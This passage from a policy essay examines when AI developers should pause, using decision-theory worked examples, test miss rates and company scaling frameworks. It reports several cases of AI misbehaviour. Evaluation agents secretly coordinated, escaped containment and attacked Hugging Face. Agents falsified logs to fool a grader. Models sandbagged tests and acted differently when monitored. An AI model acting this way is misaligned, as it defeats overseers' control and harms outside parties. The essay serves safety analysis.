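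0.95(90(1 − f) − 50m).

A perfect test gives 85.5, as before, and acting now is still worth 40.

| Miss rate m | No false alarms | f = 0.2 | f = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
| 0.2 | 76.0 | 58.9 | 41.8 |
| 0.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 27.6 |
| 0.8 | 47.5 | 30.4 | 13.3 |

If f is 0.2, waiting beats acting now only if m is below about 0.6, so a test that caught only half of all dangerous models would be good enough. This threshold depends on how large the loss from a disaster would be. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 500, nobody should take the step untested, and a pass would justify it only if m were below about 0.14.

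The assumption about false alarms also matters. If the developer could clear up a false alarm by waiting one more period, waiting would be better for any m up to about 0.94.

Developers do not know m, because they have no collection of dangerous models to try their tests on. They do know that it can rise because a test fails to bring out an ability or a model hides one. A result that arrives after the developer has taken the step is as bad as a miss, whatever it shows. An ambiguous result can lead to either kind of mistake, depending on whether the developer treats it as a pass.

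### Abilities that testing does not bring out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires evaluators to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, using its strongest settings and the best available tools. The company still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models.

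The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that true capability can be far above that bound, because a test that scores agents one at a time cannot measure what hundreds of them can do together. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark with agents that were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had worked out how to exchange messages, and that together they reached milestones they could not have reached separately. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

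According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly responsible had used an extremely large amount of reasoning, so a run of the same benchmark with less reasoning might have shown nothing unusual. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR found that the agents involved had usually received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. An evaluator who had sensibly removed the broken tasks beforehand might therefore have missed the behaviour.

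The score would have been little help. OpenAI's grader checked whether an agent's answer was right but not how the agent got it, so it would have counted some cheating as success. Attacking another company did not affect the score.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model is *sandbagging* when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an experiment on whether evaluators can catch this. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which then underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal workings and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

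Further training did solve a different problem, sandbagging. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently performed at full strength, whereas changing the prompt did not work reliably. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This hardly matters for a capability threshold, because the developer needs to know what the model can do and can test its honesty separately. The developer should do the extra training before measuring capability.

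This remedy requires a correct demonstration, which will be hard to supply for tasks that no expert can do. The researchers had trained their models to underperform, and a model that learned to do so by itself might resist the remedy more. If misaligned models are the ones that hide their abilities, a miss rate measured on ordinary models will be too low for the misaligned ones, which are the models that matter here.

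Developers can also use *monitors*, often other AI models, to check a model's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has tracked how well this works. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, adds that models in the institute's tests sometimes behaved differently when they were monitored. It also notes that the models that left things out of their written reasoning had been explicitly told to, and that the institute gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. The report is good evidence that monitoring is becoming harder, but it doesn't show that models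 now routinely hide what they are doing.

A real example came in July, when METR found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool a grader that they wrongly expected to read the records.

Models can also behave worse in a test than in a product. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked computer infrastructure during the benchmark, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Someone looking only at ChatGPT would have seen much safer behavior than the model showed in OpenAI's research systems.

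### Results that arrive too late

Some of the best tests are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The results are still useful, for example to show whether the quick tests were too strict, but a trigger that relied on them would always be at least one model behind.

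Tests can also come at the wrong stage. OpenAI's framework requires the standard tests before deployment, including the deployment of important agents that the company uses only internally. OpenAI can also choose to test a model partway through development if it expects severe risks by then. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns more generally that risks are now emerging earlier, during development.

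Testing earlier does not completely solve this, because tests can also do harm. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the end of September, after tightening controls on internet access and adding monitoring during tests.

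As with drilling for oil, the risky act itself produces the information, and AISI is trying, with its changes, to learn enough while taking less risk. But a test with less realistic access is more likely to miss what a model could do with full access.

### Results that do not settle the question

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had not decided whether the model had reached the threshold that required them, which concerns help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

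Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company activated these protections for Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold not to need them, but it had improved on some related tasks, so Anthropic began preparing the protections before it knew whether they would be needed. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on those tests, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had crossed the threshold. The tests did show that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, was not close to the threshold. They were least informative for models near it, where Anthropic says it takes longer to determine a model's status.

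The new protections included filters, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems, to make the weights harder to steal, and required two people to authorise some actions. It reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold.

Treating an ambiguous result as a positive one was a good decision here because a false alarm would have done little harm. The filters needed only moderate extra compute, and Anthropic could have switched them off again. In the worked example, however, the developer loses the whole project if the alarm is false. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore a sensible trigger for adding filters, but using it as a trigger for stopping development risks a much greater loss.

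By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that this "zone of ambiguity" was a lasting problem. Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but, as Karnofsky had explained, passing an easy test proves little. The laboratory trial had not settled the question either. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case for action.

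Ambiguous results also leave room for self-interest, and even an honest evaluator may well reach the answer they have a strong reason to prefer. GovAI reports another reason that Anthropic gave for rewriting its policy that month: reaching a higher threshold could have required very expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it.

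OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026 about Astra, a model it was still developing. After a few days of preliminary evaluations, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By then, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face.

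### Did any threshold fire before the break-in?

OpenAI had two relevant thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development at Critical until it had specified adequate safeguards.

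OpenAI had assessed its previous models as High, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, but the Critical threshold had not been triggered. The break-in happened during a test of the models' capabilities that might have triggered it. OpenAI had deliberately given the models fewer safeguards for this test than its public products have.

There were plenty of other warnings. OpenAI's own account gives this sequence:

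- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access that it should not have had.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. Staff repaired the affected system and restarted the evaluations, but the people in charge did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.
- From about 11 July, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
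- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly, without OpenAI having connected it to its own models.
- On 19 July, an OpenAI security alert prompted the investigation that made the connection the next day.

The first sign came about six weeks before the break-in, early enough to act. As with the G650's two earlier stalls, people saw something odd, dealt with the immediate problem and carried on testing. OpenAI had no rule for when an observation like this should lead it to stop.

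OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning but had not run them on these evaluations. It says its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company knew what it was looking for when it checked. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company changed afterwards. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in evaluations or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute being monitored, which seems a small burden compared with the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that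 followed the break-in.

METR's investigation is the main independent evidence about the incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. Because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these were often unreliable. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own response. What outsiders know about the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

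People also disagree about whether the models had reached Critical without anyone declaring it. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several outside experts who thought the models had. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought this was the plain reading but conceded that the words "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about it. OpenAI had said in its first public statement that it would finish reviewing the incident before taking it to its safety committees under the framework.

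The incident fits the second definition of Critical, a new kind of attack carried out given only a general goal, better than the first. But it is unclear whether Hugging Face counts as a well-defended target, or whether what 700 agents did together shows what "a model" can do. OpenAI wrote its threshold for a single system and would need to revise it to settle future cases like this one.

A similar dispute had arisen in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity. Critics said that the framework required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it had not shown. The framework partly supports both readings, because it lists the safeguards without that condition but mentions long-range autonomy when explaining the risk. OpenAI had a plan to research such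 autonomy but no formal threshold for it, and five months later its agents worked on their own for days.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could have caused catastrophic damage. Amodei also reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, and The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens. A company could make such incidents a trigger in their own right. They show how models behave in situations nobody designed, which capability tests can easily miss, but a rule based on them cannot take effect until something has already gone wrong.

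### Commitments that nobody made in time

If developers keep finding that a threshold is ambiguous or badly worded once they reach it, they may never pause development. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers ask what they would have promised a few years ago, before the answer was inconvenient, and keep that promise now.

The post imagines a commitment, written in 2020, that developers would pause if an AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour, broke out of containment in a toy example, or acted as an agent to some degree. When the post was written, AI models had already done all of these things, or nearly. The post therefore concludes that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the necessary protections and the companies have put them in place. The time to pause is when a model looks potentially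 dangerous, so it does not matter much whether it has definitely crossed each line.

One can reply that these would have been bad thresholds. Many harmless products act as agents "to some degree". Anthropic later downgraded its early threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint, which shows that people who think carefully about a danger can still set the threshold in the wrong place. Amodei, like Shah, thinks that researchers learn more from stronger models, and compares a pause in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, following the guesses of 2020 would mean discarding what people have learned since.

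The reply is right about some thresholds, but a company could use it to excuse crossing any of them. Crossing a threshold without disaster is weak evidence that the threshold was wrong. Suppose people thought it equally likely that crossing it carried a 10 percent chance of disaster or none at all. After crossing it safely, they should still think there is about a 47 percent probability that the risk was 10 percent. A developer that wants to drop a threshold needs a better reason, such as evidence that the ability does not lead to the harm people feared.

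Such a reason would be hard to find for the containment threshold. In 2020 even an escape from a toy environment might have seemed alarming enough to justify a pause. In 2026 agents escaped from a real environment and attacked another company, and OpenAI itself called this a "warning shot". Requiring a pause after a serious escape is therefore reasonable, even though the agent threshold was far too broad.

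## Where to set the threshold and how large to make each step

A higher threshold for pausing gives the developer better evidence about the faults that matter, but the developer has to build and run more dangerous models to get it. With a low threshold, the developer pauses safely but may never see those faults. For example, a rule that paused development in 2020 at the first hint of agency would have left researchers studying models too weak to teach them much about later dangers. A rule that waited for an AI to disable a power grid would produce excellent evidence, but too late to prevent the damage.

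### Was 2023 too early?

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so there was little misbehaviour to study. He thinks today's models are very different, and he expects the danger to fall greatly if researchers use a slowdown to spend another year or two on alignment before models reach critical abilities.

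This argument is convincing for experiments on misaligned agents, which nobody could have run on GPT-4, but less so for the other uses of a pause. Amodei also wants the public to have more time to decide how society should use AI, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too. Companies could have used it to protect their weights from theft, which takes years and doesn't require a stronger model.

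The argument also needs a stopping point, since next year's models will nearly always be more informative than this year's. Amodei's own forecast from September 2026 provides one. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the period in which models are informative but not yet very dangerous is short, and developers are already well into it.

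### From a test score to a decision

The worked example gives a rule for where to put the threshold. The step has a 90 percent chance of gaining 100 and a 10 percent chance of losing 500, so before any test the expected gain is 90 and the expected loss is 50. Now suppose a test result is Λ times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The result multiplies the expected loss by Λ relative to the expected gain. If stopping means giving up the project, the developer should stop when

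50Λ > 90, or Λ > 90/50 = 1.8.

A ratio of 1.8 raises the chance of danger from 10 percent to one in six, which is the break-even risk from the original example. The evidence therefore does not have to show that the model is probably dangerous.

To turn this into a cut-off score, the developer needs to know how safe and dangerous models tend to score. Suppose the scores of safe models follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of dangerous models follow one centred on 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio at a score of x is then e^(2x − 2), which reaches 1.8 at

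x = 1 + ln(1.8)/2 ≈ 1.29.

With this cut-off, 24 percent of dangerous models pass and 10 percent of safe models fail. If the curves are only one standard deviation apart, the best cut-off is 1.09, and about 53 percent of dangerous models pass. A lower cut-off would catch more of them, but it would also stop so many safe models that the developer would lose more than it gained.

| Distance between the curves | Best cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Value of waiting for the test |
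|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.09 | 53% | 14% | 48 |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.29 | 24% | 10% | 66 |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.70 | 10% | 5% | 77 |

Going ahead without a test is worth 40, and a perfect test would be worth 85.5.

The table also shows how much learning from stronger models could be worth. If studying a stronger model improved the test from the first row to the second, the gain would be about 17. If the study itself could cause the disaster, losing 500 and ending the project, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of that were below about 3 percent. Amodei's case for studying stronger models is therefore good only while the added risk is small.

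The cut-off should move when the stakes or the odds change. If the loss from a disaster is 5,000 instead of 500, the critical ratio falls to 0.18. With curves two standard deviations apart, the cut-off then drops to 0.14, which lets 3 percent of dangerous models through but stops 44 percent of safe ones. If the loss stays at 500 but the chance of danger before testing rises to 30 percent, the cut-off should fall from 1.29 to 0.62. A developer that keeps the same cut-off while its models grow more dangerous accepts more risk with each generation.

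The length of the pause matters even more. The critical ratio of 1.8 applies if a false alarm ends the project for good. If the developer could find out whether the model is safe by waiting one more period, the loss from a false alarm would fall from 100 to 5, and the critical ratio would fall to 0.09. It would then be right to stop 58 percent of safe models for a closer look, because only about 1 percent of dangerous ones would get through. A permanent ban therefore needs much stronger evidence than a short pause with clear conditions for ending it, which should start on weak evidence.

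Developers cannot draw these curves for real models, but evaluators can still ask how much more likely a result would be if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. If they cannot give even a rough answer, the test should not count for much as evidence that the model is safe or dangerous.

### How long a violator would need

A developer that trusts itself to stop can set its threshold fairly close to the danger. An international agreement needs a wider margin because some people may break it.

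Nuclear negotiators set limits by estimating *breakout time*, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its promises. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at a year or more, so that other governments could notice a violation and respond. An AI agreement could set its limit the same way, by estimating how long a violator would take to get from the strongest permitted model to a dangerous one.

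A higher limit reduces breakout time twice over, because the violator has less far to go and can use a stronger permitted model to help with the research. Suppose a violator can normally increase its effective compute ninefold in a year. If the limit is 81-fold below the dangerous level, the violator needs two years. If the limit is only ninefold below, it needs one year, and if the stronger permitted models also double the pace of progress, it needs six months. (Uranium has a similar property. A country that has enriched it to 20 percent has already done most of the work of reaching the 90 percent used in weapons.)

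Estimates of breakout time for AI would be very rough. If governments need a year to discover a violation and act on it, and the estimate could be three times too long, they should set the limit so that the estimated breakout time is three years. That might mean withdrawing models that people already use. Setting the limit below the best models whose weights anyone can download would not help, since a violator could start from those. Tighter chip controls would slow a violator down, allowing a somewhat higher limit.

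An earlier pause leaves more breakout time but gives researchers weaker models to learn from. Rivals who distrust each other should still stop further from the danger than a single careful company would.

### How far to go between tests

A well-placed threshold is of little use if tests are so rare that the developer goes far past it between them. Constant testing would be safer, but tests take time and money.

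Suppose danger begins at an unknown point, equally likely to be anywhere in the next R doublings of effective compute. The developer tests after every s doublings and stops at the first test that finds danger. Each test costs c (here a cost, not a capability), and each doubling past the point where danger begins costs L. On average the danger lies halfway through the range, so the developer runs about R/(2s) tests. It overshoots by s/2 doublings on average. The total expected cost is

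cR/(2s) + Ls/2.

Larger steps reduce the first part and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

s = √(cR/L).

With R = 12, c = 1 and L = 3, the best step is √4 = 2 doublings, or a fourfold increase in effective compute. The total cost is 6, compared with 7.5 for steps of either one or four doublings. These costs are invented for illustration, so they do not show that fourfold steps are right for any real developer.

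The best step size scales with the square root of the cost of a test divided by the harm from overshooting. If overshooting becomes four times as harmful, the developer should halve its steps. It should do the same if automation cuts the cost of a test to a quarter, so a company that uses AI to speed up its testing should also test more often.

Steps should also be smaller when tests are imperfect. If each test has an independent chance m of missing the danger, the best step size is multiplied by √((1 − m)/(1 + m)). A step of 2 doublings falls to about 1.6 at the 24 percent miss rate above, and to about 1.2 at a miss rate of 50 percent. But misses may not be independent. If a model is hiding an ability, or the evaluators lack the right tools, the next test may well fail for the same reason, and testing more often will help much less.

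The formula also assumes that a small overshoot does less harm than a large one. This is reasonable for fraud or minor hacking. But if the first model past the line could cause the whole disaster, smaller steps would not reduce the harm, because the developer would discover the danger only after crossing the line. In that case, the developer needs a trigger that fires earlier.

### Buffers in company policies

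A *safety buffer* is the gap between the trigger level and the level that a developer believes to be dangerous. Anthropic built one into its 2023 policy because it expected to have trouble stopping at an exact level, since developers train models in a limited number of sizes and good tests take time.

Anthropic's earlier policy aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests after every fourfold increase. If a model scored just under the trigger, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and would still have to grow another 1.5-fold before the model became dangerous. This remaining margin was meant to let training continue during the tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 1.5-fold increase takes about 67 days. At 81-fold a year, it takes about 34 days, which is close to the month or so that Anthropic's later policy allowed for testing.

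Building the sixfold gap into a test was much harder. For autonomous abilities, the 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten attempts, and the trigger fired when the model passed half the tasks. These pass marks are cautious, but the policy gave no evidence that they corresponded to a sixfold gap. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

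Anthropic also found that frequent testing could make the tests worse. It finished one round three days after its three-month deadline so that staff could get better results from the model, then extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a sensible reason to test less often, but a longer interval needs a larger buffer, and Anthropic did not know how large its buffer was.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold interval. If a model was just below a threshold, the officer in charge of the policy could also limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready. This option is useful because steps should shrink near a suspected danger, but the policy did not require the officer to use it.

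| Policy | When the developer tests or reports | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests every 4× in effective compute and every 3 months | 6× |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Full tests after 4× in effective compute or 6 months of other improvements | Some headroom, no figure |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tests before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and after important changes | Yes, no figure |
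| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk reports every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analyses of significantly riskier models | No figure |

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that should fire if a model might reach a critical level before its next assessment. This definition is good because it ties the size of the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level to the time between tests. The company says it may test more often or move the alert thresholds if progress outruns the buffer. It can also move a threshold that a model has already crossed, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. The framework's April version added lower "tracked" levels for less severe risks. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these levels but criticises the framework's reliance on the company's own judgement.

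Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) schedules reports mainly by the calendar, so the steps between them get larger when progress speeds up. At ninefold growth a year, effective compute triples in six months. At twice that pace, it would grow ninefold in six months, which is more than the entire original buffer. To keep to fourfold steps at that pace, the company would have to report about every four months.

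The extra analyses reduce this problem. Anthropic promises one whenever it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. At the faster pace, 30 days allows only a 1.4-fold increase. But the 30 days start when the company decides, so the gap could be much longer if it is slow or reluctant to do so.

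One could also measure the distance between thresholds in risk. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests setting one threshold at a hundredth of the risk of the next, before counting any safeguards. A company that set its higher threshold at a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would set the lower one at 1 in a million. Risk is what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate an AI model's risk well enough to tell those two figures apart.

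### Can developers predict what the next step will bring?

Small steps and buffers work best if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute, as they mostly have so far, on average. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

Predicting a particular ability is harder, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it could not predict its buffers. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were still improving quite smoothly, but said it might need numerical predictions later. Under its 2025 policy, it still planned only informal forecasts of how models would do in the next round of tests.

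Researchers have disagreed about whether abilities appear suddenly. Jason Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the scoring method. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic, for example, progress looked smooth.

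Both findings matter for dangerous abilities. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the result.

| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone trying to build a weapon needs the whole task to succeed, so the sudden rise in the second column is a real rise in danger, even though the model improved gradually. An evaluator who tests only whole tasks might see almost nothing until the danger is close. Measuring the separate steps as well could reveal the danger much earlier, and the evaluator could base the trigger on those measurements.

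Small increases in compute do not guard against every kind of jump, because a new training method or tool can improve a model without extra compute. Anthropic's 2025 policy counted such improvements in months because the company had no better way to measure them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face became more capable together when they found a way to communicate, which a forecast based on model size would not have predicted. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed OpenAI's 2023 plan to test after every doubling of effective compute, but thought it could fail in the most dangerous cases, when progress is discontinuous.

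A developer can allow for jumps if it can put an upper limit on their size. Suppose a jump could be worth as much as a threefold increase in effective compute. A developer that tests after every fourfold increase then needs at least a twelvefold buffer, before allowing any time for the tests. If it has only a sixfold buffer, it should test after every doubling. If it has no idea how large a jump could be, it cannot know whether any buffer is large enough, so it needs protections in place before it takes the step.

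## Optimal stopping models of when to pause

The step-size formula fixes a testing schedule in advance, but a developer could instead decide what to do next after each result. In an *optimal stopping* problem, someone watches a situation develop and chooses when to act. At each moment they compare the payoff from acting now with the expected value of waiting, assuming they will also choose well later. The solution is a rule, such as "act once the value reaches this level", so the time of the action depends on what happens.

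When a developer is deciding whether to train a stronger model, "stopping" means ending the delay and training it, but once the model is running, "stopping" means switching it off.

### How far benefits must exceed costs

The factory in the earlier example had one piece of news coming. In Dixit and Pindyck's main model, the news never ends. A project costs I, its value V moves up and down at random, and the firm can build whenever it likes. It should build once

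V ≥ b/(b − 1) × I.

The number b depends on the discount rate r, the volatility σ (the typical size of a year's random change in value) and the payout rate δ, which is the share of the project's value that the firm forgoes for each year it has not built:

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²].

Before the firm builds, its option is worth AVᵇ for some constant A. At the trigger, the option's value must equal what the firm gets by using it, so AVᵇ = V − I. The two sides must also rise at the same rate there, or the firm could gain by moving the trigger slightly, so bAVᵇ⁻¹ = 1. Dividing the first equation by the second gives V/b = V − I, which rearranges to the rule.

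If r and the payout rate δ are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, b is 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40 percent volatility, the trigger rises to about 3.7 times the cost. A simple comparison of benefits and costs would approve the project as soon as V exceeded I. A higher payout rate makes waiting less attractive because the firm gives up more income while it waits. With 20 percent volatility and a payout rate of 8 percent, the trigger falls to about 1.4 times the cost.

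If V stands for the benefits of a stronger AI model and I for the harm it is likely to do, the rule suggests that the benefits should be several times the harm. But nobody can measure the volatility of either, and the prospects of AI tend to change in jumps. *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence* (Gries and Naudé, 2022) uses a version with sudden jumps to study investment in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. It concludes that the effort might take too long and cost too much for most private firms. A few very well-funded private companies have led the field since. The paper's model covers the investor's profit but leaves out harm to anyone else.

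### Only the bad news matters

Bernanke's 1980 paper also contains the *bad-news principle*. Under this principle, the decision whether to wait before making an irreversible investment depends only on the possible bad outcomes, no matter how good the good outcome might be.

The widget factory shows why. Next year's price will be $300 or $100, and waiting is worth $173 more than building now. If the high price were $1,000 instead, the value of building now and the value of waiting would rise by the same amount, because the firm would end up with a factory in that case either way. The advantage of waiting would still be $173. But if the low price were $50, the advantage would rise to $423, because waiting would save the firm from a worse mistake.

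In the AI developer's example, the advantage of waiting is

0.1 × 500 − 0.05 × 0.9 × 100 = 45.5.

Doubling the gain from a safe step only lowers this to 41, but doubling the loss raises it to 95.5. The gain has a small effect because a one-period delay loses only 5 percent of it. The potential benefits of advanced AI are therefore a poor argument against a short pause, unless the pause would permanently lose some of them.

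### How many tests are enough?

In 1943 Abraham Wald, a statistician working on American military problems, devised a test that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It applies the ratio Λ from the cut-off calculation to all the results so far. The tester chooses an acceptable miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, and continues while

m/(1 − f) < Λ < (1 − m)/f.

The tester declares the model dangerous if Λ reaches the upper boundary and safe if it falls to the lower one.

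Suppose dangerous models misbehave in 5 percent of runs and safe ones in 1 percent, and the tester accepts a 5 percent chance of either mistake. The tester then clears the model if the likelihood ratio Λ falls to about 0.053 and judges it dangerous if Λ rises to 19. Each incident multiplies Λ by 5 and each clean run multiplies it by about 0.96, so one incident cancels out about 39 clean runs. The tester would clear a model after 72 clean runs in a row, or judge it dangerous after two incidents in the first eight runs.

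On average, the test takes about 110 runs for a safe model and 80 for a dangerous one. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 181 to keep both kinds of mistake below 5 percent. The boundaries already account for checking after every run, which avoids the problem drug-trial committees have with repeated looks. But the tester has to know the two misbehaviour rates beforehand, and the runs have to be independent. A model that recognises the test and behaves well throughout would pass easily.

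### When a test can cause the disaster

In Wald's problem, each additional run adds the same loss whether the model is safe or dangerous. If a run could itself cause a catastrophe, the expected loss depends on whether the model is dangerous, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Suppose one run in 1,000 of a dangerous model causes a loss of 500. The expected loss from another run is then 0.05 if the model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and 0.25 if it has a 50 percent chance. The upper boundary should therefore be lower, so that once the results start to look bad, the tester gives up sooner instead of running more tests to be sure.

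A catastrophe that ends all learning makes a bigger difference. Suppose the developer in the worked example tries out its model for one period before full use, and a dangerous model causes an incident during half of such trials. If the incident costs 5 and everyone survives, the developer can abandon the model afterwards. If there is no incident, it goes ahead. The trial is worth

0.95 × (90 − 25) − 0.05 × 5 = 61.5,

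compared with 40 for going ahead without one. If the incident is the disaster itself, the trial is worth only

0.95 × (90 − 25) − 0.05 × 500 = 36.75.

In this case, the developer would do better to skip the trial. It carries the same risk as going ahead, spread over two periods, and its results can't improve the decision. The developer would have gone ahead anyway if the news was good, and would get bad news only once there was nothing left to decide. To gain anything from caution, the developer needs evidence from something milder than the disaster, such as a contained test or a small accident.

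### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists who have applied these ideas to AI disagree most about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume it comes with time. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and the damage is proportional to how powerful it has become. Some sectors that have adopted it then cannot switch back.

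Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the rate at which it would arrive if it were. As long as no disaster occurs, μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). In their example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster that was coming would take an average of 20 years to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to 8.4 percent, and after 40 years to 3.3 percent.

The best plan is to adopt the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it to other sectors, slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Faster growth slows adoption because the potential damage grows faster too, and because most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total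 value. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

Private firms bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too early and may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, social media companies might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even though it would be disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by sector, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a good record elsewhere.

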